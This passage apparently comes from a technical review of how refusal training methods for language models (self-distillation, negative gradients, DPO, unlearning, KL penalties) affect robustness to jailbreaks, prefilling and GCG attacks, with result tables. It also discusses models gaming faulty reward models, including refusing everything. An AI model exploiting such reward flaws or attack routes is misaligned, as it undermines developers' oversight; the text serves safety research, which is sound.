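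| DeepSeek distil 1.5B | 9.0% | 54.3% | 61.0 | 73.0 |

Changing the instruction moved the score by 10 to 20 points, although every run used on-policy sampling. OPSA's gain over ThinkSafe on the same three models was only 3 to 9 points, so a modest difference in how firmly the two teachers refused could account for much of that gain.

The form of the KL loss matters too. On Qwen3-0.6B, switching OPSA from the mixed loss to forward KL alone reduced harmful responses from 15.4% to 11.8% but raised over-refusal from 6.4% to 10.3%. The reduction in harmful responses was about as large as OPSA's improvement over ThinkSafe on that model.

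A cleaner test would keep OPSA's teacher, instructions and loss, but train on responses sampled once from the starting model. Another could regenerate ThinkSafe's data at the start of each epoch, as Chen and colleagues did in Iterative-SFT. Lee and colleagues suggest iterating their method as future work.

### More selective self-distillation

Two newer methods apply on-policy distillation to only part of the response. In EOPSA, Liu and colleagues found that the longer the student's bad opening, the less often the instructed teacher could rescue the response, so training on long bad openings can teach the student the wrong behavior. EOPSA therefore starts with short responses, lengthens them once the teacher can rescue at least 75%, and trains only on tokens related to the decision to refuse. On Qwen3-1.7B, it reduced harmful responses to 8.9%, compared with 16.5% for plain self-distillation.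 In a simpler test, training on only the first 32 tokens reduced harmful responses from 45.6% to 19.7%, which supports Fu and colleagues' view that the early tokens matter most.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) builds its teacher without any instruction, by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations that makes it refuse almost everything. It then trains the student to move closer to this teacher on only 50 vocabulary items associated with refusing, using 100 harmful prompts. The average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% on Llama-3-8B, and both models refused well to begin with. The main experiments compare SafeSteer with other safety methods, not with training on fixed responses from the same teacher, so they provide little evidence about the effect of fresh sampling.

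### The same teacher with fixed or fresh responses

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher the same and varied the source of the responses. The teacher, SafeLM, is a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into its initial training by rewriting harmful web pages and adding refusals. The student, SmolLM2, is the same size and had ordinary initial training.

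Both versions trained the student to match SafeLM's token probabilities, using responses sampled from SafeLM in the off-policy version and from the student itself in the on-policy version. Both students also trained on ordinary instructions and safety examples. Shang and colleagues measured attack success on four sets of harmful requests before and after training each model for one epoch on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

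| Training | Attack success before GSM8K (%) | Attack success after GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.58 | 14.16 |
| On-policy, teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78 | 15.82 |
| Off-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.31 | 15.47 |
| On-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.16 | 5.16 |
| SafeLM itself, after the same safety training | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The two SafeLM students were about equally safe before the mathematics training, but afterwards attacks succeeded three times as often against the off-policy student. On-policy sampling made no such difference with an ordinary teacher, so the benefit depended on a teacher whose own refusals were durable.

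Shang and colleagues also looked at places where the untrained student would have written a harmful word. On-policy training lowered the probability of those words much more than off-policy training did. This is what we would expect from exposure bias, since only the on-policy student was corrected on its own harmful text.

Even in this comparison, the two versions differed in their loss as well as their sampling. The on-policy version minimised a reverse KL over the student's most likely tokens, while the off-policy version minimised a forward KL. The reverse KL puts the most weight on tokens that the student favours, so it may be better at suppressing harmful words wherever the text comes from.

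The result concerns forgetting, and the benchmarks used direct requests, not adaptive jailbreaks. The protection was also limited when harmful examples made up 10% or more of the later training data. At 10%, attack success on a different test was 51.0% for the on-policy student and 57.4% for the model with ordinary safety training. At 20% or more, the two models had about the same attack success rates.

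### Whether learning to recover requires fresh samples

Developers can also put bad openings in the training data instead of waiting for the model to produce them. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that ordinary safety training mostly suppresses the first few tokens of a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refused well, on "safety recovery examples", in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In the SFT loss, y<sub>&lt;t</sub> then includes harmful text, so the model learns to refuse after it. Measured by KL divergence, this training affected the later tokens of harmful responses more than ordinary safety training did. Fixed data can therefore change the model's behaviour on later tokens, which ordinary refusal examples leave mostly unchanged.

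RECAP applies the same idea to RL. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first showed that a bad opening can easily make a reasoning model's responses less safe. When they started the reasoning of four distilled DeepSeek models with the first 200 words from a less safe model, the average share of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 58.4% to 37.1%.

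They then trained the model to continue from flawed openings. Some harmful prompts came with the beginning of another model's unsafe reasoning, and some harmless prompts came with the beginning of an overcautious model's reasoning. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, scored the final answer and updated only the tokens that the model had written itself. The control was ordinary DAPO on the same 5,000 prompts, without the openings.

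Averaged over two models, RECAP improved safety by 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, and improved helpfulness on harmless but sensitive requests by 7.8%. The jailbreak tests did not include planted openings, so RECAP also helped against kinds of attack that its training did not imitate. Peng and colleagues also report that the models stayed safe when an attacker repeatedly replaced their reasoning.

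Both versions sampled their continuations on-policy, so on-policy sampling can't explain the difference between them. Ordinary RL could train on the model's own bad openings, but the model still had a lot to learn. One likely reason is that those openings became rare as training went on, while RECAP kept supplying bad openings. The planted openings came from other models, which shows that a model can learn to recover from bad openings without producing them itself.

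RECAP doesn't test whether the recovery has to be freshly sampled. Qi and colleagues' results with fixed examples suggest that it may not, but they used a different model and measure. The closest evidence is Fu and colleagues' prefilling results. Averaged over the five models, prefilling succeeded 36.3% of the time before training, 6.4% after ThinkSafe and 1.3% after OPSA. ThinkSafe used only fixed, safe responses and no planted openings, yet it produced most of the improvement. Exposure bias is therefore less of a problem for refusals than the theory alone suggests, and at most the last five points of the improvement could be due to fresh sampling.

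## Lowering the probability of unwanted responses

RL, DPO and on-policy distillation use a negative gradient to lower the probability of harmful answers directly, which SFT on refusals does not do. This may stop a model from complying more reliably than SFT does, depending on which responses training penalises and which responses become more likely instead.

### Where the freed probability goes

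Suppose that each possible response j has its own adjustable score z<sub>j</sub>, called a logit, and that a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

To make a response y less likely, training minimises log p<sub>y</sub>. The derivative of log p<sub>y</sub> is 1 − p<sub>y</sub> with respect to y's own logit and −p<sub>j</sub> with respect to any other logit. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the logits by

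$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

Every other response gets a boost in proportion to its current probability, so the freed probability favours whatever was already likely. In the toy example, penalising compliance once with η = 1 gives:

| Response | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the request | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.595 |
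| Refuses in its own words | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.280 |
| Refuses in an outside teacher's words | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.012 |
| Rambles without answering | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.113 |

When training lowers the probability of complying, about three quarters of the freed probability goes to the model's own refusal and less than 2% goes to the teacher's refusal. Lowering the probability of complying works well here because the most likely alternative is a refusal.

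It works badly when refusals are rare. Suppose that the response with probability 0.20 is a second way of complying, and that the only refusal has a probability of 0.01. The first step has the same arithmetic, but the result is much worse, and further steps don't help:

| Response | Before | After one step | After four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies in one way | 0.70 | 0.595 | 0.08 |
| Complies in another way | 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.78 |
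| Rambles | 0.09 | 0.113 | 0.13 |
| Refuses | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

After four steps, the model almost never gives the penalised answer, but it still complies 86% of the time and refuses slightly less often than before.

On-policy training would soon sample the second compliant answer and penalise it too, but this can do little to make refusals more likely. If ten samples contain seven answers of the first kind, two of the second and one ramble, and training penalises them all equally, the updates almost cancel. On average, the logits of the two compliant answers don't change and the refusal's logit rises by only 0.01. Negative gradients therefore can't replace a method that makes refusals common enough to sample, such as the refusal instruction in ThinkSafe.

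Penalising a response that the model would almost never give can backfire. In the original toy model, one training step against a harmful answer with near-zero probability raises compliance from 0.70 to 0.80 and lowers refusal in the model's own words from 0.20 to 0.14. The step takes almost no probability from the penalised answer but still raises the probability of the most likely response the most. Ren and Sutherland (2025) analysed this effect and called it squeezing.

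These calculations treat the logits as independent. In a real network, responses share parameters, so penalising one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. This could suppress harmful answers that were never in the training data, but it could also suppress refusals.

### When negative gradients help

Tajwar and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to separate the effects of negative gradients and on-policy sampling. They measured reward, so their results don't directly concern harmlessness or forgetting.

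The first experiments used an artificial problem in which each response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The best responses were unlikely under the starting model in one version of the problem and already likely in the other. The next experiments trained language models to write either very short responses, which were unlikely at first, or responses close to the average length, which were already common. The final experiments used general preference data to train models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters.

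One experiment tested on-policy sampling by varying how often the model generated new responses while keeping the size of each update fixed. More frequent sampling led to faster learning and higher reward when the best responses started out unlikely, but made little difference when the model was learning to write responses of average length.

Negative gradients followed a similar pattern. DPO clearly beat SFT, which trained only on the preferred responses, when the goal was short responses, but the two did about equally well when the goal was average length. DPO also did better on the general preference data. The cleanest test was in the artificial problem. There, SFT on the best of several responses trailed IPO, a relative of DPO, and adding only a term that lowered the probability of worse responses closed most of the gap.

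On-policy sampling and negative gradients also worked well together. When the goal was short responses, a version of DPO trained on fresh samples ranked by a reward model beat both ordinary DPO and PPO. Tajwar and colleagues explain that on-policy sampling supplies new responses to learn from, while a negative gradient lets the model learn more from each batch. If this carries over to refusals, both should help most with a model that usually complies, and matter little for one that already refuses.

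### Committing to one good response

Tajwar and colleagues explain both benefits with the idea of mode-seeking. They show that forward and reverse KL behave differently during training even when the model could match its target exactly. For a target distribution q, a gradient step changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_j^{\text{forward}} = \eta\,(q_j - p_j), \qquad \Delta z_j^{\text{reverse}} = \eta\, p_j\left[\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

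The extra factor of p<sub>j</sub> in the reverse KL concentrates the change on responses that the model already gives. Suppose that the toy model's target is to use each refusal 48% of the time. With η = 1, the first step is:

| Response | Now | Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.68 | −0.80 |
| Refuses in its own words | 0.20 | 0.48 | +0.28 | +0.66 |
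| Refuses in the teacher's words | 0.01 | 0.48 | +0.47 | +0.06 |
| Rambles | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.07 | +0.08 |

The forward KL raises the probability of the unfamiliar wording most. The reverse KL mostly raises the probability of the model's own refusal, and it lowers compliance faster than the forward KL does. This tradeoff is good for safety because one reliable refusal is enough.

The theoretical support is weaker for negative gradients on fixed data. Tajwar and colleagues prove that there is always some set of good and bad responses for which the negative term widens the gap between their probabilities. The good response is guaranteed to become more likely only if raising its probability does not, on average, also raise the bad one's. Two similar refusals would probably not meet this condition.

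Later work has found negative gradients less broadly useful than first claimed. They did not affect forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' four-way comparison, so their main benefit may be faster learning.

### Training on wrong answers alone

If negative gradients favour responses that are already likely under the model, penalising mistakes alone might improve it. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own freshly sampled answers, using only the correct ones in one version and only the incorrect ones in another. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

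| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on incorrect answers alone nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt and kept more variety, which is visible in the results for 256 attempts. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain from 46.7% to 53.3% is two problems. The best overall mixture included correct answers at a tenth of the weight.

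These results are surprising because the two objectives, as Zhu and colleagues write them, differ only by a constant. One maximises the probability of a correct answer, the other minimises the probability of an incorrect one, and the two probabilities sum to one. With unlimited samples, their gradients would be identical, so the difference in results must come from how training works in practice, such as using only eight answers per problem and making several updates before sampling again. Rewarding one sampled correct answer takes probability from other correct answers, while penalising a sampled mistake does not.

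The result may not carry over to refusals. The model already solved 63% of the MATH problems, so the probability removed from wrong answers could move to good ones. Zhu and colleagues also see an advantage in the penalty being weak on tokens the model is very confident about, because this protects basic knowledge of language. In a model that almost always opens with "Sure", it would also protect compliance. Variety is also less valuable for refusals than for math, where one correct answer in 256 is enough, because an attacker needs only one harmful response.

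### How the effect changes during training

Most training combines negative gradients with positive ones, and their effects may differ from those of training on negative examples alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the two parts separately. They took the responses that a model gave at the end of training and checked, at earlier points, whether each part of the update was making those responses more likely. The score is

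$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$$

where ℒ<sub>end</sub> is the SFT loss on the final responses and ℒ<sub>part</sub> is the positive or negative part of the training loss. A positive score means that this part moves the model towards its final behaviour.

When training used only negative examples, the score stayed positive throughout, which fits Zhu and colleagues' account. In DPO, the negative part had no clear effect of this kind on prompts similar to the training data. On prompts from a different dataset, it moved the model away from the final responses early in training and towards them later, while the positive part did the reverse. In PPO and GRPO, the negative part consistently had the opposite effect to the positive part. Wang and colleagues suggest that this stops the model from settling too early on a few high-scoring responses.

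The DPO result is weak evidence that negative gradients may matter more on unfamiliar prompts, where refusals need to be robust. But those prompts were ordinary requests for help, and the study did not test refusals. A positive score also doesn't show that an update is useful, because the final responses may not be the best ones. Removing the negative part of DPO early in training, when its score was negative, made the model's responses worse.

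### Preference training that weakens refusals

Negative gradients can also damage refusals. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unintentional Unalignment*, in an experiment meant to strengthen refusals. For each harmful prompt from SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. A judge model picked the refusal if only one response refused, and a reward model picked the preferred response if both refused or both complied. They then ran DPO on these pairs. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

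The models already refused fairly often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO was therefore often lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another. If the logits were independent, this would still make the preferred refusal more likely. In a real network, both refusals can become less likely while the gap between them grows. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement.

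A simplified example shows how. A language model computes a token's logit by multiplying the token's vector by the model's internal state. Suppose that the vectors have two components, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic it is:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (2, 1) | −3 |
| Yes (not in the training pair) | (−1, 0) | +1 |

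Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state along the difference between their vectors, (−1, −1). The gap between the two words' scores grows by 2, as intended, but both words become less likely and "Yes" becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Tajwar and colleagues had linked similar declines partly to large datasets and limited model capacity, but this experiment shows that the decline can happen without either.

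For longer responses, Razin and colleagues predict the problem with a score that measures how similar the model's internal states are for the two responses:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

Here S<sup>+</sup> and S<sup>−</sup> are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, tended to score highest. Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, but improved refusals less.

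The model had written these negative examples itself, so self-generated negatives are not automatically safe. But the examples were fixed before training, and with fresh samples the judge could have penalised compliant answers as they became more common. A GRPO reward that depends only on whether the model refuses would also give two refusals the same advantage, so it would not favour one over the other, although a reward that grades the quality of refusals might.

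### Preference pairs from one model or several

In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the two responses in a pair were often too similar. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that pairs can also differ in the wrong way. They gave six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters the same initial SFT, then trained them with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, using responses from different sources. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful AdvBench requests that received a fully harmful answer.

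| Model | GPT-4o preferred to the model's own | Best and worst from 11 models | Human-labelled pairs | Best and worst of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 30 | 27 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66 | 30 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66 | 39 | 41 | 29 |

Pairs written entirely by the model being trained gave the lowest rate every time. The effect was specific to safety, since all the methods did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

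Wang and colleagues argue that DPO taught the model to distinguish GPT-4o's style from its own rather than safe responses from harmful ones. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly. Safety was best when the two were moderately easy to separate. However, the researchers could not identify which features revealed a response's source. In pairs that combined human-preferred responses with the model's own, matching the average length only lowered the attack success rate from 51% to 49%, while cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60% and matching relevance raised it to 53%.

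This study does not isolate the source of the negative examples. In both the first and last columns, the model being trained wrote the dispreferred response, and the main difference is which model wrote the preferred one. The labelling also differs. In the first column, GPT-4o's response was automatically labelled as preferred, so when the model being trained had already refused, DPO would have penalised a good refusal. In the last column, a reward model chose both responses. This difference in labelling could explain much of the gap, even if writing style had no effect.

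The results are still consistent with those in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The responses in a useful pair should differ mainly in whether they are harmful. If both are refusals, the policy learns little about harm from comparing them, and if they come from different models, it can learn other differences between them.

### Unlearning harmful answers

Unlearning methods more directly train a model to stop producing particular content. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning protects against harmful questions outside the training data. They trained on 100 HarmBench questions without any jailbreaks and tested on 100 others. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and a model with its safety training removed wrote the harmful answers.

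Their method, Safe Unlearning, combines SFT on the refusals with SFT on ordinary conversations and a negative term for each harmful answer y<sub>h</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L}_h = -\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The push weakens once the answer has become much less likely than it was under the reference model. The SFT baseline used the same refusals and conversations without this term, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the negative gradient. The table gives attack success rates on the unseen questions, in percent, and over-refusal on XSTest.

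| Model | Training | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary conversations only | 74.2 | 87 | 73 | 92 | 2.8 |
| | SFT on refusals | 27.3 | 84 | 65 | 85 | 5.6 |
| | DPO, large β | 7.7 | 28 | 41 | 0 | 17.6 |
| | DPO, small β | 0.4 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 24.4 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 1.7 | 5 | 26 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary conversations only | 67.8 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 4.0 |
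| | SFT on refusals | 54.3 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 4.4 |
| | DPO, large β | 24.1 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 8.8 |
| | DPO, small β | 0.2 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 35.6 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 29.6 |

This is the best evidence that negative gradients can make refusals more robust. SFT alone hardly helped against GCG, PAIR or prefilling attacks, but adding the negative term made all three much less successful. On Mistral, over-refusal was less than two points higher than with SFT. On Llama, it rose from 4.4% to 29.6%, so some of the apparent robustness there may come from refusing too much.

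Zhang and colleagues explain the results by comparing the model's internal representations of prompts and responses. A jailbreak greatly changes how the model represents a harmful question, so a refusal learned for the plain question may not carry over. Harmful answers remain similar however the attacker asks, and even answers to different questions share phrases and steps. Penalising 100 of them therefore made others less likely too. This benefit of shared parameters seems to outweigh the squeezing effect in this case.

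Unlearning worked less well when a harmful request had many possible answers, as with persuasive articles based on false claims. It was also less effective for discrimination and for requests whose harmfulness depends on context. The models kept most of their useful knowledge. When asked 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned material, such as how a city's water supply works, Llama still gave detailed and useful answers to 97 and Mistral to 99.

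However, the SFT baseline was fairly weak. Its training data consisted of 100 refusals to plain questions and contained no harmful text, while Safe Unlearning's data included a harmful answer to each question. A comparison with SFT on Qi and colleagues' safety recovery examples, which contain harmful text, would show more clearly whether a negative gradient is necessary or exposure to harmful answers is enough.

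*JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) later compared Safe Unlearning with refusal SFT on two Llama chat models that already refused well, and found no clear advantage for unlearning. Averaged over eight tests, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 6.7% of the time after SFT and 6.2% after Safe Unlearning. On Llama 3, the rates were 5.8% and 5.9%. Before training, GCG succeeded at most 12% of the time on these models, compared with 73% or more in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so there was much less room for improvement. This matches Tajwar and colleagues' finding that negative gradients matter most when good responses are unlikely at first.

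JPU itself did better than both methods, with averages of 2.7% and 4.3%, although it does not penalise harmful answers. It finds jailbreaks that currently work on the model, trains the model to refuse them and adjusts the internal pathways they use. It therefore chooses its prompts on-policy, but its target responses are standard refusals. *SafeLLM* (2025) reports lower attack success from unlearning than from SFT or DPO, but its unlearning method also locates the tokens responsible for harm and limits which changes training can make.

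### Negatives from the current model and from elsewhere

RL penalises mistakes that the model currently makes, whereas unlearning usually penalises harmful answers written by another model. In theory, the model's own mistakes are better negatives because they have enough probability to be worth removing, and penalising them is less likely to cause squeezing. On-policy training also stops penalising a mistake as the model stops making it.

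The safety studies do not test this advantage cleanly:

| Study | Who wrote the negatives | Renewed during training | What else varied with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unintentional Unalignment* | The model itself, or a mixture of other models | No | The preferred responses and how similar the pairs were |
| *More is Less* | Usually the model itself; sometimes a pool of models | No | The preferred responses and how they were chosen |
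| *From Theft to Bomb-Making* | Another model | No | Source not varied |

Razin and colleagues found that pairs written by other models avoided the damage done by self-generated pairs, while *More is Less* found self-generated pairs to be the safest. The quality of the pairs probably explains this difference better than who wrote them. Haldar and colleagues' mixed losses combine fresh negatives with fixed ones, but they also change the positive examples. A clean test would keep the refusals the same and vary only whether the harmful answers come from another model, the starting model or the current model.

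The plausibility of a negative example may also matter more than whether the model being trained wrote it. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible but wrong answers taught models far more than other negative examples did. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains one model to write plausible mistakes for another to learn from, so useful negative examples need not come from the model being trained. Neither result concerns safety. For refusals, a plausible mistake might be an answer that opens with a warning and then gives the harmful instructions.

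## Penalising distance from the starting model

On-policy sampling and negative gradients determine which responses a model learns from and whether training makes each one more or less likely. KL regularization adds a cost for moving away from the reference model. With a coefficient β on that cost, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

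Few experiments that vary this penalty measure harmlessness. Most measure accuracy on mathematics problems, so they are better evidence of how the penalty works than of how it affects refusals.

### The best model under the penalty

The distribution that maximises this objective, π<sub>⋆</sub>, multiplies each response's reference probability by e<sup>r/β</sup> and rescales the results. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

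The result is simpler when the reward is always 0 or 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that if the reference model earns the reward with probability a, the optimum earns it with probability

$$\mu = \frac{a\, e^{1/\beta}}{(1-a) + a\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

The toy model refuses 21% of the time, so a is 0.21 if every refusal earns a reward of 1. The formula then multiplies the weight of each refusal by e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, at β = 0.5 and by e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, at β = 0.1.

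| Response | Reference model | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the request | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.00015 |
| Refuses in its own words | 0.20 | 0.631 | 0.952 |
| Refuses in the teacher's words | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| Rambles without answering | 0.09 | 0.038 | 0.00002 |
| Both refusals together | 21% | 66% | 99.98% |

The model's own refusal stays 20 times as likely as the teacher's in every column. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove that this holds for any β, because for any two responses

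$$\log\frac{\pi_\star(y_1)}{\pi_\star(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

and the last term is zero when the rewards are equal. β therefore affects how often the optimal model refuses but not how it words its refusals.

As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the filtered distribution from the section on forgetting. On-policy sampling already tends to bring the model close to that distribution, but without the penalty, every model that always refuses earns the same reward. The penalty favours the filtered distribution among them.

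A real model may also be unable to reach the optimum. Dymetman trained a very simple model to produce three-token sequences whose first and last tokens match, but each token could depend only on the one before it. At β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. A weak penalty may therefore preserve little variety, though refusals don't need much.

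### When the reference model complies

The penalty contains no information about harm. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the optimal policy is the reference model, so the penalty cannot teach a model to refuse. Where the reference model complies with harmful requests, the penalty counteracts the reward for refusing.

The size of this effect depends on the prompt. The next table gives the results of Dymetman's formula for prompts that the reference model refuses at different rates.

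| Reference model refuses | Optimum refuses, β = 0.5 | Optimum refuses, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 99.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 21% of the time | 66% | 99.98% |
| 1% of the time | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| Once in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% |

The reference model rarely refuses an effective jailbreak, so a fixed β preserves the most compliance on the prompts where the developer most wants to reduce it. On prompts the model already refuses, the penalty helps keep those refusals, which is the idea behind the bounds on safety drift in the next section.

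Theory from other settings also suggests that the penalty's effect depends on how good the starting model is. *RULE* (2025), which trains models to say they don't know about certain topics, concludes that the penalty improves generalization when the reference model is already well aligned. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety and helps generalization if the base model is capable, but may hinder learning if it is weak.

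Developers often use much smaller coefficients. At β = 0.001, the formula implies that the optimal policy would almost always refuse in every row of the table. In the last row, the lack of sampled refusals, rather than the penalty, would then limit learning.

The value of β is also hard to interpret without knowing the starting model and the reward. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% success rate requires a β of 0.23 for a model that starts at 10% and 0.45 for one that starts at 50%. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten.

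### Limiting reward hacking

Developers usually add the penalty to limit reward hacking. Suppose a faulty reward model scores the toy model's rambling response 1.1 and a refusal 1. The optimal policy then rambles 99.99% of the time at β = 0.01, 54% at β = 0.1 and 27% at β = 0.5. But at β = 0.5 it still complies with the harmful request 23% of the time. A stronger penalty weakens every effect of training, so it reduces the harm from the faulty reward but also the improvement the developer wants.

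*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point in general terms and describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge because it does not correct the reward. Two experiments suggest that other methods can do better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β while training a small model to summarise text. Higher values kept the model closer to its starting point, but a method that suppressed updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher true reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a different form of regularization worked better than training with or without the penalty.

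The penalty may not help at all if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argue that KL regularization does not mitigate these "heavy-tailed" errors. A safety classifier that can only output 0 or 1 avoids this problem, although it can still be wrong.

The penalty can restore reward hacks that training would have reduced. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without the penalty cut the share of hacks among rewarded answers to about 10 percentage points below the base model's level. Raising β to 0.3 returned that share to the base model's level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. This follows from the fixed ratios above. If a checker counts some harmful answers as refusals, the penalty preserves the ratio between those answers and real refusals, which helps only if training would otherwise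 have made the ratio worse.

In refusal training, a common form of reward hacking is to refuse everything. The penalty is better suited to preventing this, because the reference model usually answers harmless prompts correctly.

### Different treatments with the same name

Researchers use "KL regularization" for several penalties that constrain different things. The standard penalty is a reverse KL, measured on the model's own responses to all the training prompts. The version of ThinkSafe with a KL term and the training in *Safety for Whom?* instead used a forward KL on harmless prompts only. This forward KL penalty can reduce over-refusal without directly pushing the model to keep complying with harmful prompts as it did before training. Results for one of these penalties may not apply to the other.

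The direction of the KL also affects what the penalty preserves. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions while training models to reason. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, the quantity being penalised, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The model stayed close to the reference on the responses it still gave but dropped others. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL best predicted forgetting, so a penalty may keep reverse KL low and still allow a good deal of forgetting.

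Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one. In the toy case, this is the same as weakening the penalty. Training to the optimum at β = 0.5 raises refusals from 21% to 66%, and repeating this with the resulting model as the reference raises them to 94%, exactly the optimum at β = 0.25 from the original reference. In real training, the two can differ. *Gradient Regularization* reports that resets improved on standard GRPO, but that starting with a smaller β did not produce the same benefit.

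Developers also put the penalty in different places, and the choice can change what the model learns. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training estimates it from samples. For a response y from the current model, let δ = π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)/π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x). The three common estimators are

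$$k_1 = -\log\delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log\delta$$

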